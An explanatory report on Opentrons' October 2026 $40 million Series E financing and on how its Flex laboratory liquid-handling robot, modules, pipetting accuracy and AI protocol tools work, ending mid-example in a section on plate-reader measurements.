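# Opentrons' $40 million financing of October 2026 and the use of AI in laboratory robots

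## The October 2026 financing and the company behind it

Opentrons Labworks is a New York company that makes robots for biology laboratories. The robots are liquid handlers, which measure liquids and move them between tubes and plates in place of a person with a hand pipette. On 29 October 2026 the company announced a $40 million investment round led by the healthcare investor Avego. It intends to spend the money on its current robot, the Flex, and on software that connects the robot to AI systems.

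### Why laboratories move so much liquid

A pipette is a hand-held tool that draws a set volume of liquid into a disposable plastic tip and releases it somewhere else. The volume is usually between one and a thousand microlitres (millionths of a litre), and a drop from a tap holds around fifty. Much of laboratory biology consists of moving liquids this way. To copy a stretch of DNA, for example, a researcher mixes the sample with an enzyme that does the copying, short pieces of DNA that mark where copying should start, and the building blocks for the new strands, then heats and cools the mixture.

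The work adds up because researchers seldom run one reaction at a time. They compare many samples, repeat each one to see how much results vary by chance, and add controls whose outcome they already know. They usually use a hand-sized plastic plate with 96 small wells in eight rows of twelve. Putting a sample and three other liquids into every well takes 384 transfers. A pipette with eight tips reduces that to 48 movements if the liquids are already in a matching layout. Most transfers also need a fresh tip to keep traces of one sample out of another. Over a long afternoon, a person may skip a well or fill it twice, and a slightly wrong volume is hard to see. SiliconANGLE's *Y Combinator grad Opentrons raises $10M for its biotech-focused robots* (2018) says the company's robot frees up biologists' time and reduces errors.

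A liquid handler follows a protocol, the biologists' term for the written recipe for an experiment. The robot's protocol is a program that specifies, step by step, which liquid to take, how much, and where to put it. Once written, the program can be run again later, or in another laboratory that has the same robot with the same equipment on it.

This happens in a wet lab, a laboratory for physical experiments with liquids, cells or chemicals. James Atwood, the chief executive, bases the company's pitch on the difference between this work and research on a computer. In a January 2026 release from Opentrons, Atwood argued that AI can already design molecules and predict protein structures, but that turning the predictions into medicines still takes physical experiments, "millions of them".

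Opentrons sells two liquid handlers. The OT-2, released in 2018, does basic liquid transfer. The Flex, released in 2023, is for longer workflows in genomics (the study of DNA), proteomics (the study of proteins) and the search for new antibodies. Customers can add hardware modules, such as heaters and shakers, that sit on the robot's deck, or buy a package for one kind of job. When the Flex launched, packages started at just under $20,000 for dividing a liquid into equal portions, under $40,000 for purifying proteins with magnetic beads, and under $50,000 for preparing DNA for sequencing.

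Opentrons has promoted its products as low-cost from early on. When it announced the OT-2, Opentrons (2018) claimed that up to 90 percent of biologists still ran experiments by hand because automation was too expensive and too complex. SiliconANGLE printed the same sentence almost word for word, so the figure is the company's own estimate rather than a reporter's finding, and "up to" makes it imprecise. On its About page, Opentrons estimates that the world has ten scientists for every laboratory robot and says it wants to reverse the ratio.

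### The terms of the round

A private company raises money by selling new shares to investors in rounds. By custom, the rounds after the earliest "seed" money are lettered in order, so a Series E is a late round. The letter does not indicate the round's size or price.

The fullest account is Bipsiq's *Opentrons Labworks Raises $40 Million in Series E Funding Led by Avego* (2026), a short item on a site that covers startup funding. It names Avego as the lead investor and BroadOak Capital Partners as the other investor. Simplify's *Opentrons*, a company profile on a job-search site, reproduces two more reports in full, from the news sites TechStartups (30 October) and hi-Tech.ua (2 November). TechStartups agrees with Bipsiq on the amount, the date and the investors, and lists the valuation as "Not disclosed". None of the three items quotes anyone at Opentrons, Avego or BroadOak, or gives the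 company's revenue. All three could rest on a single announcement, so their agreement provides less confirmation than three independent reports would.

Both investors specialise in the field. Avego Healthcare Capital describes itself as a private equity firm investing in a few healthcare sectors, including life science tools, a category that includes pipetting robots. It emphasises helping companies find and fix weaknesses in their operations and decide where to spend on staff and infrastructure. BroadOak Capital Partners invests directly in life science companies and also works for them as an investment bank. Opentrons named neither firm among its backers when it raised its largest round in 2021. TechStartups lists two of those earlier backers, SoftBank's Vision Fund and Khosla Ventures, as existing investors, but does not report that either put money into the new round.

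The reports give overlapping but different accounts of how the money will be used. Bipsiq lists robotics, software and data infrastructure, with a focus on experiments that AI helps to direct. It also lists faster protocol development, connections to other makers' instruments and entry into new markets. Hi-Tech.ua names the Flex hardware, tools for analysing experiments, plans for text and voice commands, and a cloud-based library where scientists could publish their own protocols and run those of their peers. Nobody has published a breakdown of how the money will be divided.

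According to hi-Tech.ua, Opentrons thinks of the library as a scientific version of GitHub, the website where programmers store and share source code. The idea is older than the Flex. SOSV's *OpenTrons*, a page by one of the company's first investors, describes an online platform, Mix.Bio, where users of the original robot could design, share and run protocols. In January 2025 Opentrons announced that its Protocol Library had passed 100 protocols for the Flex, and that it planned to add more through agreements with makers of genomics and proteomics tools. According to hi-Tech.ua, the new money would add a place where scientists themselves publish protocols, search for their peers' protocols and use them on compatible hardware. The description is so brief that it is hard to judge how far this goes beyond what the company has offered before.

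Opentrons measures its reach by its installed base, the number of robots it has placed with customers. According to Bipsiq, the company puts that number at more than 11,000, in over 80 countries. Nine months earlier, in its release about Atwood, Opentrons said it was more than 10,000. The two figures suggest an increase of about 1,000 robots, but both are minimums, so the true increase could be much smaller or larger.

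It is also unclear what the number includes. Bipsiq refers to robots that Opentrons has deployed, while hi-Tech.ua describes them as currently in operation. A running total of machines shipped would include any that customers have since retired or left unused, and the company has been selling robots for about a decade. The reports do not separate the cheaper OT-2 from the Flex, so the total is a poor guide to sales of the Flex, the product that the financing is meant to expand.

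Opentrons reports customers at all of the top twenty American research universities and at fourteen of the fifteen largest biopharmaceutical companies. It made nearly the same claim in February 2024, when it announced a new chief innovation officer. Both counts are close to their maximum, and an institution can qualify as a customer with a single robot in one department, so the figures don't show how much these institutions use what they bought.

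### From a community laboratory to SoftBank

Opentrons began in a community laboratory in Brooklyn, a shared workspace where people can do biology without a post at a university or a company. The company's press page still carries a March 2018 headline about a robotics startup "Founded In A Community Hackerspace By A Leftist Activist". Accounts of the founding differ slightly. According to Bipsiq, William Canine and Chiu Chau founded the company in 2014, but SiliconANGLE gives the year as 2013. SOSV lists four founders, adding the software engineer Nicholas Wagner and a Jonathon Badal, apparently the Jonathan Brennan-Badal who later ran the company.

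The first product, the OT.One, was an open-source machine whose design anyone could inspect and modify. SOSV called the project the "personal computer" of laboratory robotics. Laboratory automation already existed in large, expensive installations, and Opentrons wanted to put a small machine on an individual researcher's bench. The OT-2 followed in March 2018, together with a tool for building protocols without writing code and a $10 million seed round. Khosla Ventures led the round, and the other investors included Lerer Hippeau Ventures, former Pfizer chief executive Jeff Kindler and a fund of the startup programme Y Combinator.

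Covid-19 led Opentrons to provide medical tests as well as make robots. Its subsidiary, the Pandemic Response Lab, ran testing laboratories for hospitals and health systems. In September 2021, Opentrons (2021) reported more than 4.5 million patient tests over the previous year. Hospitals elsewhere bought OT-2 robots to process their own samples. Also in 2021, Opentrons acquired Neochromosome, which engineers cells by rewriting long stretches of their DNA, and Zenith AI, a maker of machine-learning tools for people who do not program.

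In the September 2021 release, Opentrons announced its largest round, a $200 million Series C led by SoftBank Vision Fund 2, with participation from Khosla Ventures. Opentrons planned to spend the money on new robotic tools, new diagnostic tests, more diagnostic laboratories and a larger biofoundry, a facility for building and testing engineered DNA at scale. The release doesn't give a valuation. The $1.8 billion valuation usually cited for the round comes from other sources, including hi-Tech.ua and the startup database startups.one.gob.es. Opentrons has claimed only "unicorn status", which means a valuation above $1 billion.

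Opentrons seems to have gradually dropped the diagnostics business from its descriptions of itself. In 2022, when it hired Eva Boratto, a former chief financial officer of the pharmacy and insurance group CVS Health, it was still describing plans to grow in clinical diagnostics. By the launch of the Flex in 2023, its standard company description listed two business units, robotics and Neochromosome, and left out the Pandemic Response Lab. In the 2024 release, the company credited its unicorn valuation to the OT-One and the OT-2 alone, although it was also running a large testing operation when investors valued it in 2021.

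Atwood had led the robotics side of the company since April 2023 when he became chief executive in July 2025. The company did not announce the appointment until January 2026. Brennan-Badal was chief executive at the time of the SoftBank round and still held the post in February 2024.

Opentrons raised roughly $20 million more in late 2025, between the SoftBank and Avego rounds, but this round is poorly documented. VCBacked's *Opentrons* (2025), a page in a funding database, dates the latest round to December 2025, labels it Series D, and gives the company's total funding to date as $20.1 million. That total cannot be right, because Opentrons had already raised $200 million in one round. The database most likely recorded the amount of the newest round as the total. The Series D label does fit the sequence, since a Series E implies an earlier Series D.

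| Date | Round | Amount | Lead investor | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | Seed | $10 million | Khosla Ventures | Opentrons |
| 2020 | Series B | $20.6 million | Not stated | startups.one.gob.es (amount) |
| September 2021 | Series C | $200 million | SoftBank Vision Fund 2 | Opentrons |
| December 2025 | Series D | About $20 million | Not stated | VCBacked |
| October 2026 | Series E | $40 million | Avego | Bipsiq |

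These five rounds add up to about $291 million, a total that no database gives. Simplify lists $270.8 million over six rounds, about $20 million less, possibly because it omits one of the two rounds of that size. TexAu's *Opentrons*, which dates the Series B to 2020, lists $241 million and stops at the Series C. Startups.one.gob.es also stops there, with a total of €210 million, and lists further seed money, a Series A, a loan and a convertible note, most of them without amounts. A convertible note is a loan that later turns into shares, so one database may count it separately while another includes it in the round in which it converted. TechStartups took the safest position and declined to give a lifetime total, saying that nobody has reconciled the figures.

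### Why the size of the round does not reveal the company's value

Forty million dollars is one-fifth of what Opentrons raised in 2021. It is also small for a Series E: Simplify rates it below average and shows comparison figures that start at $100 million. A reader might conclude that the company is now worth much less than $1.8 billion. It may be, but the size of the round is no evidence of how much less, because the amount a company raises and the value investors place on it are different quantities. The fraction of the company that the new investors receive connects them:

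value after the round = money raised ÷ fraction of the company sold

If the $1.8 billion valuation of 2021 included the new money, SoftBank and its partners paid $200 million for about 11 percent of Opentrons. If it did not, the company was worth $2 billion after the round and they received 10 percent. The percentage sold in 2026 is unknown. Opentrons is worth $4 billion if Avego and BroadOak together received 1 percent for their $40 million, $1.8 billion if they received 2.2 percent, and $200 million if they received 20 percent. A round one-fifth the size means a company worth one-fifth as much, or $360 million, only if the new investors bought the same 11 percent.

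A company can sell a different fraction of itself in each round. How much it raises depends partly on its plans. The 2021 plan included diagnostic laboratories and a biofoundry, both expensive to build and staff, while the 2026 plan centres on one robot and its software. The amount also depends on how much money investors have to offer. In an announcement about its own finances, BroadOak Capital Partners described an industry "hampered by lower volumes of financings", in which companies had few alternatives. Scarce capital can shrink a round, lower its price, or do both, and the amount alone does not show which.

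The lack of a disclosed valuation is slightly more informative. Companies like to publish a valuation that has risen, so leaving it out is evidence of a flat or lower one, but the evidence is weak because rounds of this size are commonly announced without a valuation. TechStartups covered ten financings in the roundup that included Opentrons, and five of them, including all three $40 million rounds, came without one.

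Even a published valuation would not show whether the shares had gained value, because a company's value and its share price can move in opposite directions. An invented company with 180 million shares at $10 each is worth $1.8 billion. If it issues 60 million more over the next few years and new investors then pay $8 a share, the company is worth $1.92 billion, but everyone who bought at $10 has lost a fifth of their money. Late investors also often negotiate the right to get their money back first if the company is sold. A headline valuation is calculated as if all shares had the same rights, so a company can keep the figure high by giving new investors better terms.

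The available evidence about the business is mixed. Opentrons has more robots in the field than in 2021, and in about twice as many countries. But it also appears to have lost a testing operation that handled millions of samples a year at the height of the pandemic, when investors set the earlier price. Revenue figures would help weigh the growth against that loss. Comparing the Series E and Series C share prices would show directly whether the 2021 investors' shares have gained or lost value, but none of the reports on the round gives either price.

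## How the Flex carries out an experiment

The Flex is an enclosed machine that stands on a laboratory bench. It is 87 centimetres wide, 69 deep and 84 high, and weighs 88.5 kilograms, according to Opentrons' *System Specifications*. Plates, tips and liquids sit on a flat aluminium deck at the bottom, and the instruments that handle them hang from a moving frame above. According to the *Introduction* to Opentrons' manual for the robot, users can swap the instruments and modules themselves, and the robot works with other makers' chemicals and plasticware. Its software is open source.

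### The parts that move

The deck has twelve slots in four rows and three columns. Rows run from A at the back to D at the front, and columns from 1 on the left to 3 on the right, so slot D3 is at the front right. Every slot has the same standard footprint, so a 96-well plate, a rack of tips or a trough of liquid can go in most positions. A laboratory can add a fourth column on the right for storage. The pipettes cannot reach that column, so the robot has to move a plate or tip rack into the main area before using it.

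According to Opentrons' *Robot Components*, a motorised frame called a gantry carries the Flex's instruments left, right, backwards and forwards over the deck, and separate mounts raise and lower them. The layout resembles that of many 3D printers. The Flex has no jointed arm, although some reports on Opentrons mention robotic arms. The gantry's horizontal movement is precise to 0.1 millimetres, which is enough to put a tip into the middle of a well on a 96-well plate, where the wells are 9 millimetres apart.

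The gantry takes pipettes with 1, 8 or 96 channels, and each channel holds one disposable tip. Opentrons' *Pipettes* lists six models, two for each number of channels. The 1-channel and 8-channel models handle either 1 to 50 or 5 to 1,000 microlitres, and the 96-channel models handle either 1 to 200 or 5 to 1,000. A 96-channel pipette can fill a whole plate in one movement, but it takes up both pipette mounts, so the robot cannot carry a second pipette. Users can instead set it to pick up a single tip, a row or a column.

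The smaller pipettes pick up tips by pressing down into them. Pressing into 96 tips at once would take enough force to warp the deck, so the large pipette hooks onto a metal adapter under the rack and pulls the tips upwards.

A gripper moves the plates, using two parallel paddles that close on a plate's sides. The gantry lifts the gripper, carries it across and lowers the plate into its new position. The gripper has its own mount and works with any of the pipettes. It can only handle items whose digital description includes instructions for holding them. According to Opentrons' *Using Labware with the Gripper*, these include the company's own "Tough" range of plates, its tip racks and most flat-bottomed plates. To move any other standard plate, a user has to edit its description by hand.

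### What the modules add

A robot with pipettes and a gripper can combine liquids and rearrange plates. Most experiments also need heat, mixing or a measurement, which the modules provide. Opentrons' *Modules* describes all the modules below except the vacuum module, which Opentrons advertises in a separate brochure.

| Module | What it does | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Heater-Shaker | Heats to 95 °C, shakes at 200 to 3,000 turns a minute | Warm reactions, mixing |
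| Temperature Module | Holds a steady 4 to 95 °C | Keeping enzymes cold |
| Thermocycler | Runs a programmed series of temperatures | Copying DNA |
| Magnetic Block | Holds a plate close to strong fixed magnets | Purifying DNA or protein |
| Absorbance Plate Reader | Measures how much light each well absorbs | Protein concentration, bacterial growth |
| Automated Vacuum Module | Draws liquid through a filter | Purifying DNA or protein |
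| Stacker | Stores plates and tip racks and feeds them to the deck | Long runs |
| HEPA/UV Module | Filters the air and disinfects with ultraviolet light | Work that contamination would spoil |

Many of the robot's workflows depend on the magnetic block, which has no moving parts. To purify DNA, the robot mixes a sample with tiny magnetic beads whose coating binds DNA. The gripper puts the plate on the block, and the magnets pull the beads to the side of each well. The pipette then removes the liquid, with its unwanted proteins and salts, while the DNA stays on the beads. After a few washes, the robot adds a liquid that loosens the DNA from the beads, and the pipette collects the DNA.

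The plate reader shines light of one colour through each well and measures how much gets through. It has a separate detector for each of the 96 wells and comes with four colours as standard, between blue and red. Its scale is logarithmic, so a reading of 1 means that a tenth of the light gets through, and a reading of 2 means a hundredth. According to Opentrons' *Absorbance Plate Reader*, the scale runs up to 4, but accuracy figures are given only up to 3. At the four standard colours, a well with a true value of 1.0 could read up to 0.02 too high or too low. The reader does not work without the gripper, which takes the lid off and puts it back.

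Heating and temperature cycling can take much longer than pipetting, so recent versions of the robot's programming interface let a protocol start a module and run other steps while the module works.

### A run from start to finish

A serial dilution shows how these parts work together. Researchers dilute a sample, then dilute the result, and so on, to make a series of weaker and weaker samples. They use the series to find, for example, the lowest dose of an antibiotic that stops bacteria from growing.

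In a twofold dilution across the twelve columns of a plate, each well in column 1 starts with 200 microlitres of sample. Each well in the other columns starts with 100 microlitres of diluent, which is usually water or a salt solution. The robot moves 100 microlitres from column 1 into column 2 and mixes, then moves 100 microlitres from column 2 into column 3, and so on through column 12. Each of the 11 transfers halves the concentration, so column 12 ends up at 1/2,048 of the original strength.

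A user can write the protocol in Python, a widely used programming language, or build it in Protocol Designer, a graphical tool that needs no code. Opentrons also offers ready-made protocols in its library and a paid service that writes them to order, and its OpentronsAI tool drafts them from descriptions in ordinary language. In plain words, the program for the dilution looks like this:

```
the 96-well plate is in slot D1, with sample in column 1
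the trough of diluent is in slot D2
a full rack of 200 µL tips is in slot C1
the pipette is the 8-channel model, 5-1000 µL

pick up 8 tips
for each column from 2 to 12:
    move 100 µL of diluent from the trough into the column
drop the tips

for each column from 1 to 11:
    pick up 8 new tips
    draw 100 µL from the column
    release it into the next column
    mix 5 times
    drop the tips
```

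The eight-channel pipette handles all eight rows of a column at once, so the plate holds either eight copies of the dilution or dilutions of eight different samples. The program uses eight tips for the diluent and 88 for the transfers, which together make up one full rack.

The first four lines are declarations. Each type of plate and rack has a digital description that gives measurements such as the depth of the wells and the distance between them, and the software uses these to calculate where each tip should go. Mistakes are common in declarations. If someone loads a deeper plate than the one in the program, the pipette still goes to the height calculated for the shallower plate. Users can make a similar mistake with the deck, because its bins, chutes and storage slots contain no electronics and the user has to enter in the software which of them are fitted and where.

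Before using real samples, a user can simulate the protocol on a computer, without a robot. The simulation lists the steps, which reveals errors such as a missing plate or too few tips, but it cannot detect the wrong liquid in the trough. A protocol can also leave some values, such as the number of samples, for the user to enter just before a run.

For the dilution, someone then puts the plate, trough and tips in the declared slots on the deck, closes the door and starts the run from the touchscreen or a computer app. New pipettes need calibration first. The user attaches a metal probe to the pipette and presses a button, and the gantry moves the probe to machined points on the deck. A sensor registers each contact, and the software stores the pipette's exact position.

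During the run, an optical sensor checks that the pipette has picked up its tips. Pressure sensors detect the surface of a liquid as a tip approaches it, so the robot can raise an alert when a well is empty. However, the eight-channel pipette has pressure sensors only on its first and last channels, and the 96-channel pipette also has just two. In the dilution, the robot could detect an empty well in row A or row H, but not in the six rows between them.

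When something goes wrong, a strip of lights on the front of the robot shows the kind of problem. Solid yellow means a software error, and blinking red means a physical one, such as an instrument crashing into something. Pulsing yellow means the robot is in error recovery mode, in which the run has stopped at a failed step and a person can fix the cause and try the step again, skip it or cancel the run. If this happens at night in an empty laboratory, the samples sit until morning, and some may spoil.

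A dilution alone produces a plate of liquids and a log of the steps, but no measurements. If the protocol uses the plate reader, the user can download the readings from the app's record of the run, according to Opentrons' manual for the reader. A camera inside the enclosure can also photograph and film the deck.

A protocol can use a measurement to decide a later step in the same run. Opentrons' *Absorbance Plate Reader Module*, a product brochure, gives an example in which the Flex measured protein samples of different concentrations alongside standards of known concentration. The standards provided a curve for converting light readings into protein concentrations. The robot then diluted the samples to the same concentration and measured them again to confirm the result. To make 100 microlitres at 0.5 milligrams per millilitre from a sample at 2 milligrams per millilitre, for example, it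 combines 25 microlitres of sample with 75 of diluent. A person would otherwise have to calculate each dilution and pipette a different volume for every well.

### How small pipetting errors add up

Suppose every well holds exactly 100 microlitres of diluent, but the robot delivers 95 microlitres of sample at each transfer instead of 100. The concentration after each transfer follows from the volumes:

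new concentration = old concentration × volume moved ÷ (volume moved + diluent in the well)

The factor is 100/200, or one half, with a correct transfer and 95/195, or about 0.487, with the short one. Each column is then 2.6 percent weaker than it should be relative to the one before, which would be hard to notice. The error compounds over 11 transfers, so the last column ends up about 25 percent too weak. A researcher using the plate to find a drug's lowest effective dose would overestimate how much drug was in the weakest wells, and so could report too high a dose.

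This robot has a problem with accuracy, or systematic error, which is how far the average delivered volume is from the requested one. Precision, or random error, is how much the volume varies from one transfer to the next. The usual measure of precision is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation as a percentage of the average. A pipette set to 100 microlitres that delivers 95 every time is perfectly precise but 5 percent inaccurate.

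Random errors affect a series less than consistent ones because transfers that are too large partly offset those that are too small. If the transfers averaged 100 microlitres with a standard deviation of 5 percent, the concentration in the last column would typically be off by about 8 percent. A small volume error changes the concentration by about half as much in percentage terms, and 11 independent errors typically combine to √11 times a single one, rather than 11 times.

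Opentrons publishes figures for both kinds of error. They depend heavily on the volume:

| Flex pipette | Volume | Systematic error | Random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-channel, 1–50 µL | 1 µL | ±8% | 3.5% |
| 1-channel, 5–1000 µL | 50 µL | ±0.5% | 0.3% |
| 1-channel, 5–1000 µL | 200 µL | ±0.5% | 0.15% |
| 8-channel, 1–50 µL | 1 µL | ±10% | 6% |
| 8-channel, 5–1000 µL | 50 µL | ±2.5% | 0.6% |
| 8-channel, 5–1000 µL | 200 µL | ±1% | 0.25% |
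| 96-channel, 1–200 µL | 1 µL | ±10% | 3% |
| 96-channel, 5–1000 µL | 50 µL | ±2.5% | 1.25% |
| 96-channel, 5–1000 µL | 200 µL | ±1.5% | 1.25% |

The figures for 1 microlitre apply to the smallest tips, which hold 20 microlitres. With a 50-microlitre tip, the 1-channel pipette's random error at that volume doubles to 7 percent. Opentrons therefore advises using the smallest tip that a protocol allows.

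The company gives no error limit for the 100 microlitres in the example. For the large eight-channel pipette, the limits on systematic error at the nearest volumes are 2.5 percent at 50 microlitres and 1 percent at 200. If every transfer were 1 percent short, the last column would be about 5 percent too weak, and if every transfer were 2.5 percent short, it would be about 13 percent too weak. A shortfall of 5 percent would put the pipette outside its specification, but a pipette within its specification can still distort the end of a long dilution. An individual pipette may do much better than these limits.

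The Flex is somewhat more accurate than its predecessor, the OT-2. Opentrons' *OT-2 Pipettes* lists a systematic error of up to 15 percent at 1 microlitre for the OT-2's single-channel pipette, compared with 8 percent for the Flex. The difference is small at 1,000 microlitres, where the errors are 0.7 and 0.5 percent.

Calibration on the Flex establishes where the pipette is. It does not correct the volume delivered, and Opentrons tells users that they do not need to calibrate this, so a pipette that delivers 95 microlitres instead of 100 can still pass. A laboratory can check the volume by weighing the output, since 100 microlitres of water weighs about a tenth of a gram, or by dispensing a dye and measuring the colour.

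The error also depends on how the program fills the plate. If the same pipette dispenses the diluent and is 5 percent short there too, each well holds 95 microlitres and receives 95 more. The dilution factor is then 95/190, exactly one half, so the concentrations are correct although the volumes are low. The full 25 percent error appears when the shortfall affects only the transfers, which could happen if someone filled the plate with a different instrument, or if the sample is thicker than the diluent and clings to the tips. Opentrons supplies separate settings for watery, thick and easily evaporating liquids, which change how fast the pipette draws and how quickly the tip enters the liquid.

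### Which workflows Opentrons supports

Opentrons sells packages for particular jobs, which it calls workstations. One group of these prepares DNA for sequencing. A sequencing machine cannot usually read a raw sample, so a laboratory first breaks the DNA into fragments, attaches short known sequences to their ends and cleans them up, often with magnetic beads. In January 2025 Opentrons (2025) launched a larger version of the workstation for less than $100,000, including the stacker. The company says this version runs the most popular preparation methods hands-free for up to 96 samples, or more with some technologies.

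The proteomics workstation followed in February 2025, at a price that Opentrons described as "mid-five figures". It prepares proteins for the laboratory's own mass spectrometer, an instrument that identifies molecules by their mass. The robot purifies the proteins on magnetic beads, and an enzyme cuts them into shorter pieces. It can also measure how much protein each sample contains and attach chemical labels that let researchers compare several samples in one measurement.

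Opentrons offers two methods for purifying plasmids, the small rings of DNA that biologists use to carry genes into cells. Opentrons' *Flex Plasmid Prep Workstation* (2024) describes a package that breaks open the bacteria in 8 to 96 samples and purifies their plasmids with magnetic beads. The package cost $44,500 at a discount in early 2024. The newer vacuum module draws the liquid through a membrane that holds back the DNA. Opentrons claims that with this module the Flex can go from a pellet of *E. coli* bacteria to purified plasmid without an operator's help.

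Makers of laboratory supplies are adapting some of their products to work with the robot. MilliporeSigma (2025), a subsidiary of the German company Merck KGaA, signed a multi-year agreement to automate its test kits on a custom Opentrons workstation. In October 2025, BD (2025), a medical technology company, announced plans with Opentrons to connect the Flex to BD's Rhapsody system, which lets researchers study several kinds of molecules in each of many individual cells. The plans include verified protocols and a new module that would let the robot handle part of the workflow.

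### What people still do by hand

"Hands-free" describes only the run itself. Before it starts, someone has to collect and label the samples, thaw the chemicals, fill the troughs and load the tips. Switching to a different kind of experiment can mean rearranging the deck and entering the new layout in the software. A laboratory that moves from the OT-2 to the Flex also has to adapt its old protocols, because the Flex cannot run them directly.

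Some long runs need a person to step in. The robot drops used tips into a bin on the deck, and if the bin fills up, the run has to stop while someone empties it. Opentrons says that an optional chute, which drops waste into a larger container below the bench, means "fewer stops". A person also has to move any plate that the gripper cannot hold.

After the run, someone usually carries the plate to the next machine, such as a sequencer. Cleaning is also manual. The Opentrons maintenance guide recommends switching off the power and removing the instruments, modules and plates before cleaning, and checking for wear and damage at the same time.

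Opentrons says the Flex is not certified or validated for diagnosing patients or for making medicines under the quality rules known as good manufacturing practice. A laboratory that wanted to use the robot for either kind of regulated work would have to show for itself that the robot and its protocols were reliable enough.

### The patent restriction in Europe

Laboratories in much of Europe cannot buy the proteomics workstation or the plate reader. When Opentrons launched the workstation in February 2025, it said that neither product was for sale in countries belonging to the European Patent Convention, which covers the European Union and several other countries, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Norway. Opentrons cited a third party's European patent application, EP 4078144, and a German patent, DE102019134846, as the reason. It did not name the owner of either.

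A patent application is only a request, and Opentrons has not reported a lawsuit or a court ruling, so the company may have held the products back to avoid a legal claim. The plate reader is probably the source of the problem, because the workstation contains it and the notice does not restrict the workstation's other main modules, the heater-shaker and the magnetic block.

The notice of the restriction was on the Opentrons product page for the reader in December 2025 and in the robot's manual in July 2026. In August 2026 the workstation's page still listed it as "not available for sale in Europe".

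European laboratories can still buy a Flex with other modules, but without the plate reader they have to measure their samples on another instrument. Unless they connect that instrument to the robot themselves, a person has to carry the plate to it and enter the results before the robot can act on them.

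## What the AI features do and which of them exist

A Flex with a plate reader can act on its own measurements, but only if the protocol includes instructions for doing so. Besides OpentronsAI, which drafts protocols, the company and its press coverage describe several features that use or support AI, some available now and others only planned.

| Feature | What goes in | What comes out | Status |
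|---|---|---|---|
| OpentronsAI | A description of an experiment, or an existing protocol | A protocol the robot can run | Available with a free account |
| Protocol Visualization | A finished protocol | A step-by-step preview | Available since April 2026 |
| Camera | A view of the deck | Photographs and live video | Available, off by default |
| Image analysis | Camera images | A response from the robot | "Coming" in June 2026 |
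| NVIDIA project | Simulated and real laboratory work | Training data for robot models | In development since February 2026 |
| HighRes workflow | A request in ordinary language | A plan for two companies' equipment | Demonstration announced for February 2026 |
| Larger protocol library | Scientists' own protocols | Protocols for others to run | Plan reported in November 2026 |
| Text or voice commands | Typed or spoken requests | Actions by the robot | Plan reported in November 2026 |

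### How OpentronsAI writes a protocol

OpentronsAI runs in a web browser. The user fills in forms about the type of experiment, the robot's instruments and the plates, then describes the liquids and the steps. According to Opentrons, OpentronsAI produces a protocol either in Python or for Protocol Designer, the company's no-code tool. It can also change an existing Python protocol, for example to add a stacker. The user downloads the resulting file and imports it into the robot's app.

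According to Opentrons' marketing e-book *From Plain English to Protocol* (2026), the tool asks clarifying questions, accepts a laboratory's written procedure for doing the work by hand, and can revise a protocol to save time, chemicals or plastic. The e-book's examples are routine jobs, such as setting up plates for DNA copying or moving promising samples to a new plate.

In a March 2026 interview with The Robot Report, Atwood said the tool combines large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text to produce text and computer code, with retrieval-augmented generation. When a scientist describes an experiment, the software first searches Opentrons' documentation and its collection of past protocols for similar material. It then gives that material and the request to the model, which writes a new protocol. A general-purpose model may be able to describe a serial dilution but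 not produce the exact commands that a Flex accepts, so relevant examples should reduce errors.

In the e-book, Opentrons instead describes the tool as "trained on" verified protocols. Training changes the model, while retrieval only adds material to the model's input for one request. Opentrons may do both. The size of the collection is also unclear. The e-book mentions thousands of public protocols in one place and hundreds of verified ones in another, so many of the thousands may be unverified.

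Opentrons promises a "validated, runnable protocol" in the e-book, but warns in its manual that OpentronsAI can make mistakes and tells users to review what it writes. Both statements can be true if "validated" means only that the robot can carry out the commands, because a program can run perfectly and still dilute the wrong samples. Neither document gives an error rate. In the e-book, Opentrons also promises a 10- to 20-fold improvement in experimental accuracy, without explaining what it measured or what it compared the result with.

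### Previewing the robot's steps

On 16 March 2026, Opentrons announced Protocol Visualization, which lets users watch a protocol on screen before running it. The feature arrived with version 9.0 of the Opentrons App, which is dated 10 April on Opentrons' *News* page. It needs only a protocol file, written by a person or by OpentronsAI, and works without connecting to a robot. The user can play the protocol like a video or jump to any step, and see where the pipette is, how many tips remain and how much liquid each well should contain.

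The preview does not need AI. The software works through the commands in order and keeps count. When the program moves 100 microlitres from one well to another, the software subtracts that amount from the first and adds it to the second. This makes some mistakes easy to find. Opentrons' *Protocol Visualization*, a manual page for the version that works with the OT-2, shows a serial dilution that would run out of tips before its last transfer. The software marks the step where this happens but cannot show details of any later steps, so the user may have to fix one error before finding the next.

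Atwood told The Robot Report that the preview lets researchers understand "exactly how the robot will behave". That is much more true of the commands than of the liquids. If a pipette will deliver 95 microlitres instead of 100, the preview still shows 100, because it is based only on the volume the program requests. The simulation has also missed errors in commands. Opentrons' release notes for version 8.0 of the robot's software list a known problem in which simulation raised no error when a protocol tried to detect liquid with a part of the pipette that has no pressure sensor.

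### Cameras and image analysis

Every Flex has a two-megapixel camera. According to Opentrons' *Using the Camera*, the camera provides live video and takes still images, either at points set in the protocol or automatically after a crash or other error. Users can download the images after the run. Opentrons' *Camera steps* describes the images as a way to check on important steps while away from the bench. In these uses, a person interprets the images.

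Opentrons wants software to do some of this. The e-book's road map marks OpentronsAI as "Today", camera vision on the Flex as "Coming" and autonomous experimentation as "Future". With camera vision, the robot would use images to recognise what is happening on the deck and respond. Elsewhere, Opentrons writes as if the Flex already supported "real-time perception and feedback". The road map is probably more reliable, because it gives each feature a status and agrees with the camera manual.

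### Does the Flex adapt to changes in colour or cloudiness?

hi-Tech.ua's report on the financing, which Simplify reproduces, credits the Flex with a more advanced ability to monitor samples during a run using visual analysis and machine learning. If a solution changes colour or becomes cloudier, the robot can supposedly change the doses or the order of the steps. The report cites no company document or demonstration for this.

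No such document or demonstration has been found. Neither SiliconANGLE's report on the same round nor the opening of the company's announcement mentions the ability. The robot's release notes up to version 9.1.1, which was out by July 2026, list image capture, liquid detection and recovery from collisions, but no feature that interprets an image or uses one to change a dose. Opentrons could have added one later, but it still described the ability as "Coming" in June, and one unsourced paragraph from November is not enough evidence that it now exists.

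The plate reader can do something similar, and may be the source of the confusion. Cloudy liquid lets less light through, so biologists often estimate how densely bacteria have grown by shining orange light through a culture. In plain words, part of a program that uses the reader's measurements might look like this:

```
move the plate to the reader
measure every well in orange light
return the plate to the deck

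for each well with a reading above 0.8:
    add 50 µL of diluent
```

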